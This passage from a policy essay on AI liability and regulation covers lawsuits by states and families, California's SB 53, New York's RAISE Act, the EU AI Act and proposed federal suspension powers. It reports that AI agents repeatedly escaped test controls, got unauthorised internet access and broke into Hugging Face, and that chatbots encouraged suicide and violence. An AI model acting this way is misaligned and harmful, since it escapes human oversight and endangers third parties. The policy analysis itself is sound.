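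However, a plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before seeing many internal documents. That requires alleging enough facts to make the claim plausible, which is difficult when the company holds those facts. LASST could do so largely because OpenAI had published a technical report and METR an independent one. In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. If the court agrees at this stage, the plaintiff may never see the records that would show what OpenAI knew.

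Even successful discovery may tell the public little. A company can usually withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, and judges often approve orders that stop the other side from sharing what it reads. Most cases settle before trial. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over harm to teenagers, including suicides, on undisclosed terms. A federal judge had allowed the best-known of these cases to proceed in 2025. The families had good reason to settle rather than risk losing after years of litigation, but no jury decided whether the companies had been careless.

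A settlement can require disclosure, as in 1998, when Minnesota's settlement with the tobacco industry made the companies open millions of pages of internal documents to the public. State attorneys general can also use a settlement to control a company's future conduct. Their $17 billion settlement with Meta in August 2026, over social media's effects on children, included default time limits and an independent auditor, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A family that sues while it has medical bills to pay can rarely hold out for such terms.

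### How a safety claim becomes a legal duty

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in a case that doesn't require the state to show that it lost money. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that it removed safeguards during tests and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

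California can treat a statement likely to mislead the public as an unfair business practice, even if the company never sold anything to the victim. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Those policies are voluntary, but breaking them can be evidence that the company's public statements were false.

California's other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covered problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. States have tried to extend it to dangerous products, with mixed results. Three paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after California courts held them responsible for lead paint in homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the company's sale of a lawful product. California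 will have to show a danger to the public, and one past accident may not be enough, which is presumably why the state emphasises that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing.

OpenAI says California has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes the company as saying that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's objection has some merit, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also hacked into real systems. Attorneys general, who in most states must win elections, have power because they choose whom to sue, though a judge can reject a weak case.

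*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation, the profits from the allegedly unlawful conduct and an injunction. Counting each of the 80 incidents as one violation would produce a penalty of only $200,000, but counting misleading statements could produce far more. In a 2022 case about surgical mesh, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications. A judge would set any penalty against OpenAI, because California doesn't use juries for claims under its Unfair Competition Law.

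#### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency has demanded documents, reportedly about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena gives investigators some of the benefits of discovery before they decide whether to sue, but it is not a finding that a company broke the law.

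The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first act of deception, but it can obtain an order that requires the company to keep its promises and carries large penalties for violations. In 2011, the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it anyway. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 without admitting wrongdoing. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating the order. A promise in an AI developer's safety framework could become legally enforceable in the same way.

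California has also used a binding agreement to turn a company's safety promises into obligations. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed an agreement with Attorney General Rob Bonta that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

A company can avoid liability under deception law by making vaguer promises, or none at all. Laws that require developers to publish their safety policies make deception law more useful because developers can no longer stay silent.

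#### Florida and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the dangers of ChatGPT. PPC Land reports that the suit makes ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and fraud, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for harm allegedly caused by reckless conduct. The risk of paying damages personally gives a chief executive a reason to be cautious regardless of the company's finances.

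On 14 October eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) describes their allegations that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (Farrell, 2026) describes similar accusations. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". These cases concern a product on sale, so the states can compare OpenAI's statements to parents with the chatbot's responses to their children, whereas the California case concerns tests that the public never saw.

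Besides seeking money, Florida asked the court on 28 September to temporarily block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Courts rarely stop a product before deciding whether its maker did anything wrong, but if this court grants the request, one state judge would have a power over frontier AI that no federal agency has. The judge would have no expert staff, would have to rely mostly on evidence chosen by the two opposing sides, and would not be responsible for the other developers, which would carry on.

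The attorneys general don't seem to think lawsuits are enough. In September, 25 of them urged Congress to create mandatory federal oversight of safety testing, with investigators who have direct access to companies' records. They also asked Congress to leave states free to pass and enforce stricter laws.

### When the defendant runs out of money

Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of child users. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needs court approval.

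An American bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Injured people are generally paid only after the costs of the bankruptcy and the lenders who hold the company's assets as security. For example, if a sale raised $32 million and those costs and lenders took $12 million, remaining creditors owed $200 million would share $20 million, or ten cents for each dollar owed. A family with a $5 million claim would get $500,000, perhaps a third of which would go to its lawyer.

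The buyer in such a sale can usually take over the business free of most old claims, so a chatbot can keep running while the people it harmed share whatever is left. The most valuable assets may also include users' private conversations. *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (TechSpot, 2026) reports the states' objections. Character.AI says user data will move with the service, except the accounts and data of users under 18. Creditors, including injured users, would gain from a higher price for that data, so their interest in compensation conflicts with other users' privacy.

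Lawyers who are paid a share of what their clients recover may choose a weaker case against a rich company over a stronger one against a company with little money. Plaintiffs therefore look for richer defendants. The families who sued Character.AI also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology.

Insurance can pay when the company can't, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted a broader clause for policies that protect directors and professionals, which excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. A hospital whose policy contains such a clause might itself have to pay for a chatbot's mistake, or demand that the developer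 promise to cover it.

Specialist insurers sell some of this cover separately and want to examine the AI first. Armilla, for example, evaluates a company's model before insuring it against poor performance. When somebody sues a customer, a liability insurer often controls the defence and decides whether to settle, and a quiet settlement is usually cheaper than a public trial.

### Illinois considers a liability shield

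In February 2026 an Illinois state senator, Bill Cunningham, introduced SB 3444, which would have protected developers from lawsuits over the worst disasters. Its definitions, as PPC Land (2026) sets them out, were precise:

- **Model:** a frontier model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than $100 million of computing.
- **Harm:** at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of property damage.
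- **Cause:** a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model doing something without meaningful human involvement that would be a crime if a person did it.
- **Developer's conduct:** the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before release.

The developer had to explain in the protocol how it tested for these harms, what level of risk would make it act, how it protected its model's weights and whether it used outside assessors. It could remove trade secrets before publishing. It could also meet the bill's requirements by accepting the EU's safety rules for such models or agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. The shield would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

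OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, and a spokesperson said it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, and an Anthropic official called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which would require safety and child-protection plans and incident reports, and would make developers liable for some harm to children.

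In April, Senator Cunningham wrote that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief for AI developers. An advocacy group reported that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though asking about "exempting" companies encourages that answer. OpenAI later withdrew its support for the bill, and attention in Illinois turned to SB 315, a bill that would impose audit requirements on developers.

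### Is there a good case for a shield?

Developers have reasonable grounds to want some protection from liability. They release one model nationwide, but juries in different states may disagree about whether the same precautions were adequate. OpenAI's representative told Illinois legislators that a "patchwork" of state requirements could create friction without improving safety much. A developer that can't predict its liability may hold back a useful model, much as DuPont stopped supplying material for medical implants.

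A liability shield can also reward companies for disclosing problems. LASST based much of its case on OpenAI's own technical report, and California has cited OpenAI's later admissions about its agents. Other developers may respond by investigating less, as Ramakrishnan fears. Protecting companies that report problems would help to correct that.

But SB 3444 would have rewarded developers for the wrong disclosure, a safety plan published before release. California already requires such plans from large developers without giving them immunity, and the bill did not specifically reward a developer for revealing an accident. Munis notes that the bill also had no means of enforcing the plan, so a developer could have published an excellent one and then followed it badly. If the developer was careless but not reckless, victims of a covered disaster could not have collected damages from it.

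Oddly, the thresholds would also have protected developers only when the harm was large. If a developer's carelessness let its model help someone make a chemical weapon, the developer could be liable if the weapon killed or seriously injured 90 people, but the shield would apply if the number reached 100. The Future of Life Institute's draft bill uses almost the same thresholds to impose strict liability instead.

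Liability does little to prevent a disaster that costs $1 trillion, because no developer could pay for it. A supporter of the shield could cite this limit, but SB 3444's protection began at $1 billion, which the largest developers could easily pay. For disasters that cost between $1 billion and the most a developer can afford, the shield would have removed an effective incentive to prevent them.

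It would also have made it harder to find out what happened. To sue, victims would have needed to allege facts suggesting that the developer was reckless, and the best evidence would usually be in the developer's private messages. Without that evidence, a court might dismiss the case before discovery, and the public could then learn less about a disaster that killed 200 people than about a minor accident.

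The nuclear industry's liability is capped, but victims are guaranteed money and a regulator licenses reactors. Weil told Politico that protecting AI developers without comparable regulation would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested compulsory insurance as a better intermediate step, because it would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are.

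A narrower protection could encourage candour while restricting victims' claims less. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and injured passengers can still sue. A similar rule for AI could spare developers a fine if they promptly report a near miss, or stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence. Plaintiffs could still obtain the underlying records and claim for any harm.

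## Binding rules, from duties to disclose to the power to block a model

A legislature can give every developer the same duties in advance, whereas a court usually has to wait until somebody is hurt and sues. These laws differ greatly in how much power they take from developers. A law that makes a company publish its test results leaves all other decisions to its executives, but one that lets an official suspend a model can take away their most important decision, whether to keep the model available.

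By early December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws that make developers disclose how they handle the largest risks. Of these four, only the EU could also order a company to withdraw a model. Congress had passed neither kind of law, although its members had proposed both.

### Duties to publish and report

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must follow their own safety frameworks and publish a report on each new frontier model, including the results of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), developers must tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an incident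 that poses an imminent threat, and the law protects employees who report certain dangers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles California's law because Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring the two closer, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. But New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and California has no equivalent.

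The EU's AI Act goes further. A company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Because these duties are broad, the European Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice that explains how a developer can meet them. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing it is optional, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

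| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
| **Who has the heaviest duties** | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations, whatever their revenue |
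| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is more |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Attorney General and the new office | European Commission, through its AI Office |

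Illinois has become the third American state with such a law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging around rules that require developers to write and publish safety frameworks, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts are part of it.

The laws differ in who can see a developer's documents. Under SB 53, anyone can read a developer's framework, apart from the parts it redacts, so a journalist can compare it with what the company did. A company that signs the EU's code sends its framework and a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Officials who can read the full documents and ask for more can find problems more easily, but outsiders have to trust them to act on what they find.

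#### What counts as an incident

A reporting duty covers only what the law defines as an incident. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if it met another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

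Deadlines also start only when a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI announced its part in the attack the day after discovering it, so even a 72-hour deadline would not have informed the public any sooner. A report of the agents' unauthorised internet access in May could have helped more, but a shorter deadline won't make a developer report a warning it doesn't recognise.

There has been little enforcement so far. The RAISE Act isn't in force yet, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public. When California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, it relied mainly on much older consumer-protection and nuisance law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

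### What a $1 million fine can deter

The smallest company that counts as a large developer under SB 53 has annual revenue of $500 million. The maximum fine for one violation equals about 18 hours of that company's revenue, and less than an hour of revenue for a developer with $10 billion a year.

A developer that delays a new model by a month loses only part of that month's revenue, because its older models keep selling. If it lost a tenth, the smaller company would lose about $4 million and the larger one about $83 million. If its framework called for another month of testing, either company would save money by skipping the testing and paying the fine, even if it were certain to be caught. The fine would exceed the loss from the delay only if the delay cost the smaller company less than 2.4% of the month's revenue, or the larger one less than 0.12%.

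A court might count several violations, which would raise the total penalty. But the developer can release the model without breaking the law if it drops the extra month of testing from its framework and publishes its reasons.

The fine works better for duties that are cheap to meet. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident costs far less than $1 million, so a developer has little to gain by refusing. A company found to have lied about its safety practices also risks more than the fine, since customers, investors and plaintiffs could use the finding against it. SB 53 can therefore make a developer more open about its decisions without making it much more careful.

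The EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly revenue is about 11 days of sales for a large company. The developer with $10 billion a year could owe $300 million, more than three times what the month's delay would cost it. Running the test would therefore be cheaper if the developer thought its chance of paying the full fine was above 28%. Whether the Commission will ever fine an American developer that much depends on politics as well as law.

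### Can a legislature keep up?

Laws usually change more slowly than AI models, which change every few months. The EU's AI Act is the standard example. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models midway. The Commission could not fine a developer of such a model until more than five years after the proposal.

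California was much faster. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) records that Senator Scott Wiener proposed adding transparency requirements for frontier developers to SB 53 in July 2025. They took effect less than six months later. The bill was quick to write partly because it required a practice that many companies had already adopted.

Only California's legislators can change the definitions in SB 53. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review them every year and recommend changes, according to the California Legislature. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, those models will stay outside the law until the legislature amends it. New York's new office may be able to respond to some changes sooner by writing rules, and the EU can revise its code of practice without amending the AI Act.

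AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A developer can update its framework as soon as it discovers a new danger, and is then legally bound by the new version. But it can weaken the framework just as quickly. A legislature that wants both speed and public control has to let an official make decisions about particular models, which requires a much stronger law.

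### Laws against releasing a dangerous model

California nearly enacted SB 1047 in 2024. According to a second analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a model and make sure it could shut the model down. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess the risks and put in place reasonable safeguards, subject to an outside audit. The bill would also have prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

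SB 1047 would have let developers judge for themselves whether the risk was reasonable, without getting the state's permission, and the Attorney General could have sued those who judged badly. Its fines would have been much larger than SB 53's. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which would be $100 million if that computing cost $1 billion.

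Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also prohibited certain risky releases, but the final version doesn't. Both states ended up requiring developers to explain their decisions instead of forbidding the most dangerous ones.

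The EU can block a model, but only in the European market. The AI Office can demand documents from a developer and test the model itself. If the documents or tests give serious reason to suspect a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, up to the 3% maximum. But an American developer could comply by withdrawing its model from Europe while still selling it everywhere else, and Europeans would still be exposed to cyberattacks launched with it from other countries.

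### What Congress might do

None of the federal proposals was law in early December 2026. They give the government different amounts of control.

The weakest proposal would let officials examine a model before release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days beforehand, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains. The White House's current process is voluntary. Three weeks is enough to find some dangers, and the agency might persuade a developer to wait, but access alone wouldn't let it block the release.

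A later Warner bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, seems to go further by creating an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the request, as any senator can.

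Other proposals would keep a model off the market until the government acts. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), would set up a federal testing programme that developers would have to go through before deploying an advanced model.

In September 2026 Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, were negotiating a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would place a duty of care on developers, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators disagreed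 over who should run the safety tests and had published no text. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Several House members want the federal government to have emergency powers over AI models. Two of them introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers to be able to slow down or shut down their most advanced models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to take emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

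The SAFE AI Act, which three representatives outlined on 19 November, would combine disclosure duties with fines and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text.

#### How the FRONTIER Act would suspend a model

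The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. Its sponsors were still revising it in November. As introduced, it would impose duties much like California's, plus annual audits. The largest developers would also need a government-licensed organisation to keep checking whether their safeguards were adequate.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out how an emergency order would work:

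1. If the licensed organisation decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
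3. To go on longer, the Secretary must make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The resulting order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a fresh finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $300 million over 30 days. That could exceed two months' revenue for the smallest developers in the bill's top tier, which starts at $5 billion over three years, or about $139 million a month. Willful defiance would also be a crime. The maximum penalty for breaching the reporting duties is $1 million a day. Because each day counts as a separate violation, a developer that withheld a report for a month could owe $30 million, while SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million.

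The power covers only very large dangers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. If testers discovered a week before release that a model could break into hospital networks, the Secretary could suspend it only by showing that one attack might do that much harm. If the likely result was ten deaths at one hospital, the chief executive would still decide whether to release the model.

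The bill would also limit the government by making these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This responds to a real problem. In August 2026, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration had dealt with new models from Anthropic and OpenAI unpredictably and by opaque standards, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). An official with no written power to block a model can still pressure a company, which then has no order to appeal.

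The bill deals less well with the problem of speed. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing outside checkers, and the largest developers would then have up to a year after the first licence was issued to hire a checker. If the department took the full 180 days, developers would not have to hire one until at least a year and a half after the bill became law. The first report could come six months after that.

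The bill would let the department raise its computing threshold as technology changes, so it could exempt ordinary models if they come to need more than 10^26 operations. But the department couldn't lower the threshold to cover smaller models if more efficient training makes them dangerous, which is the change critics of computing thresholds worry about most.

### Models that never leave the company

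A developer can do a lot of harm with a model it has not released. The 2026 break-ins all happened during the companies' own tests, before release or outside the products customers use, so a regulator who only approved releases would have had no decision to make. Release rules could make this problem worse by giving developers a reason to keep their strongest models for internal use, where nobody outside the company checks them.

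After the break-ins, a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate for independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition argues that voluntary transparency goes "only as far as tech companies will allow".

Existing laws do little to regulate internal models. SB 53 requires the quarterly risk summaries but gives the state little power to act on them. The EU's duties largely depend on a company offering its model in Europe, so they mostly don't apply to a model kept inside an American laboratory. Revenue thresholds leave another gap. A developer that spent billions on a powerful model and used it only for its own research might earn too little to count as a large developer under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act narrows this gap by lowering the revenue requirement to $50 million over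 three years, with at least $1 billion of spending on AI, but a company with no sales would still fall outside the upper tiers.

In other respects the FRONTIER Act covers internal use well. Losing control of a model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, and a developer would have 72 hours to report it. The licensed checkers would examine risks from internal use, and the Secretary could suspend a model even if it had never been released to customers.

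Internal use is harder to gate than release. A developer has to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so a regulator can't require full test results before the first use. It could instead require testing in stages. The developer might first have to test the model on computers with no internet connection, then show the results to an outside checker before letting thousands of employees or automated agents use it. SB 1047 came closest to this approach, because its duties began before training and it prohibited using an unreasonably dangerous model as well as releasing one. The first stage would matter most, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's accidents both happened during tests that were supposed to be sealed off.

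### Two ways to be wrong

An official who can block a model can make a false approval, which lets a dangerous model through, or a false refusal, which stops a model that would have done no serious harm.

Suppose officials examine 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Their tests catch 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag 19 of the 190 safe ones. Officials would block 27 models and let two dangerous ones reach the market. About 70% of the blocked models would be safe, even though the tests correctly clear 90% of safe models, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones.

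Such a record might be worth having, even though it would look terrible. Suppose each 45-day suspension costs $450 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users, or about $12 billion for all 27. If each dangerous model had a 10% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, and the developers fixed the 8 that officials caught, the suspensions would prevent $40 billion of expected harm. The suspensions would cost more than they saved if the expected harm from each dangerous model were below about $1.5 billion. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, which is much of why people disagree about blocking powers.

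Wrongly approving a model mostly harms people with no connection to the developer. They may be able to sue, but only after the harm and only for what the developer can pay. If a model is wrongly blocked, much of the harm falls on the developer and the customers who would have used it. For example, if the model was unusually good at finding security flaws, a hospital might be hacked through a flaw it would otherwise have fixed.

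An official who wants to avoid complaints might well approve too many frontier AI models. A blocked developer knows what it has lost and has lawyers, lobbyists and customers to complain on its behalf, while the people whom a false approval would hurt don't know who they are until it happens. Frontier AI may therefore be an exception to the common view that regulators are too cautious because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug but hardly notices the patients who die while waiting for a good one.

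Time limits reduce the harm from wrongly blocking a model, since a 45-day order can hold the developer back for only 45 days. But if the government can't make its case in time, the order lapses and the model goes ahead, even if no one has shown that it is safe. Emergency orders also come too late once a developer has published a model's weights, since thousands of people may have copies by then. Only a check before release can work for those models.

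The FRONTIER Act's test for licensed checkers favours approval. They would assess whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with enormous benefits could therefore pass despite a considerable chance of disaster, and those killed might not be the people who stood to benefit.

### Do officials know enough to decide?

Regulators have less information than developers, and this matters more when they can block a model. A badly designed disclosure rule creates some needless paperwork, but a poorly informed regulator with the power to block could keep a useful model off the market or approve a dangerous one.

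Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows enough about how to evaluate these models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, similarly argues that experts can learn a lot by attacking a model but can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe.

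This is a strong argument against trusting an official certificate of safety, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to the developer, which also lacks those methods and has more reason to be optimistic. The weaker the science, the more the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to show that a model is dangerous, so uncertainty favours release. Requiring developers to show that a model is safe could, with today's tests, delay nearly every release. A legislature might sensibly vary the burden of proof by type of danger, for instance by placing it on the developer only when a model has already been shown to be capable of helping with a biological weapon.

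A government can also close part of the gap by hiring experts and giving them access, but it has to pay for them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill as introduced gives its new office no budget, no special hiring authority and very little power to charge fees. The bill's section on reporting allows only a fee to cover the cost of registering developers. The post argues that the Commerce Department's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have been a quicker place to start. An office that has to compete with AI companies for staff and rely on them for information would have formal authority over releases, but the companies would keep most of the real authority.

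### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, which is called preemption. Otherwise, states can keep regulating. A federal AI law could therefore set minimum requirements and let states add stricter ones, or it could prohibit stricter state rules.

Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, and New York later decided that 24 hours was safer. New York could require 24 hours if the federal rule were a minimum standard. If it were a maximum, New Yorkers would have to persuade Congress or a federal agency to change the rule, and a developer opposed to the change would need to defeat it only at the federal level.

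The best argument for a national maximum is that frontier developers usually release the same model throughout the country. If California demanded a month of extra testing, Texans would probably wait for the model too, although they can't vote for California's legislators. If the national rule is only a minimum, the strictest large state can end up making policy for everyone. A national maximum at least gives all Americans some say.

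But this argument assumes that Congress will write an adequate rule and keep it up to date. California, New York and Illinois completed their laws in little more than a year, while Congress passed no frontier safety law. If Congress set a weak maximum and then failed to agree on improvements, no state could require more.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One opponent told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety, but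 judged that its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

The FRONTIER Act, which followed a month later, is narrower. It would stop states from making their own rules that require developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws, such as those against fraud. The SAFE AI Act would set only a minimum, which Rep. Sara Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling", according to her office. The version of Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's draft that Reuters described would override state AI laws.

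The FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year after enactment to publish a framework that meets the federal rules. If the bill preempted SB 53 immediately, they could have no legal duty to have a framework during that year. The summary from Trahan's office refers to "new" state obligations but names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill is aimed at, so it is unclear how much of those laws would survive in the meantime.

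States would keep some power to enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could choose to receive developers' incident reports and could sue a developer for breaking its reporting duties. However, while a suit by the US Attorney General was under way, a state could not sue the same company over the same violation, and any such case it had already filed would have to pause. A federal administration friendly to a developer could therefore sue it, settle for a small sum and leave California with little or nothing to pursue.

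## Who writes the safety standards and who checks compliance

Legislatures have left much of the technical detail in these laws to others. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, the EU's AI Act relies on a code of practice, and the FRONTIER Act would assign much of the checking to licensed private organisations. The people who write standards and check compliance can therefore gain much of the power that a law takes from a developer's executives. Many of these people work for the developers or depend on them for money.

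### How a standard gains force without being a law

A standard that no law requires can still help decide a lawsuit. California's SB 813, a 2026 law about private organisations that assess AI, went through several versions that gave their work different amounts of weight in court. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient dangerous medical advice, the patient sues the developer, and an approved organisation had assessed the model beforehand. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the legislature's record, would have treated the patient very differently:

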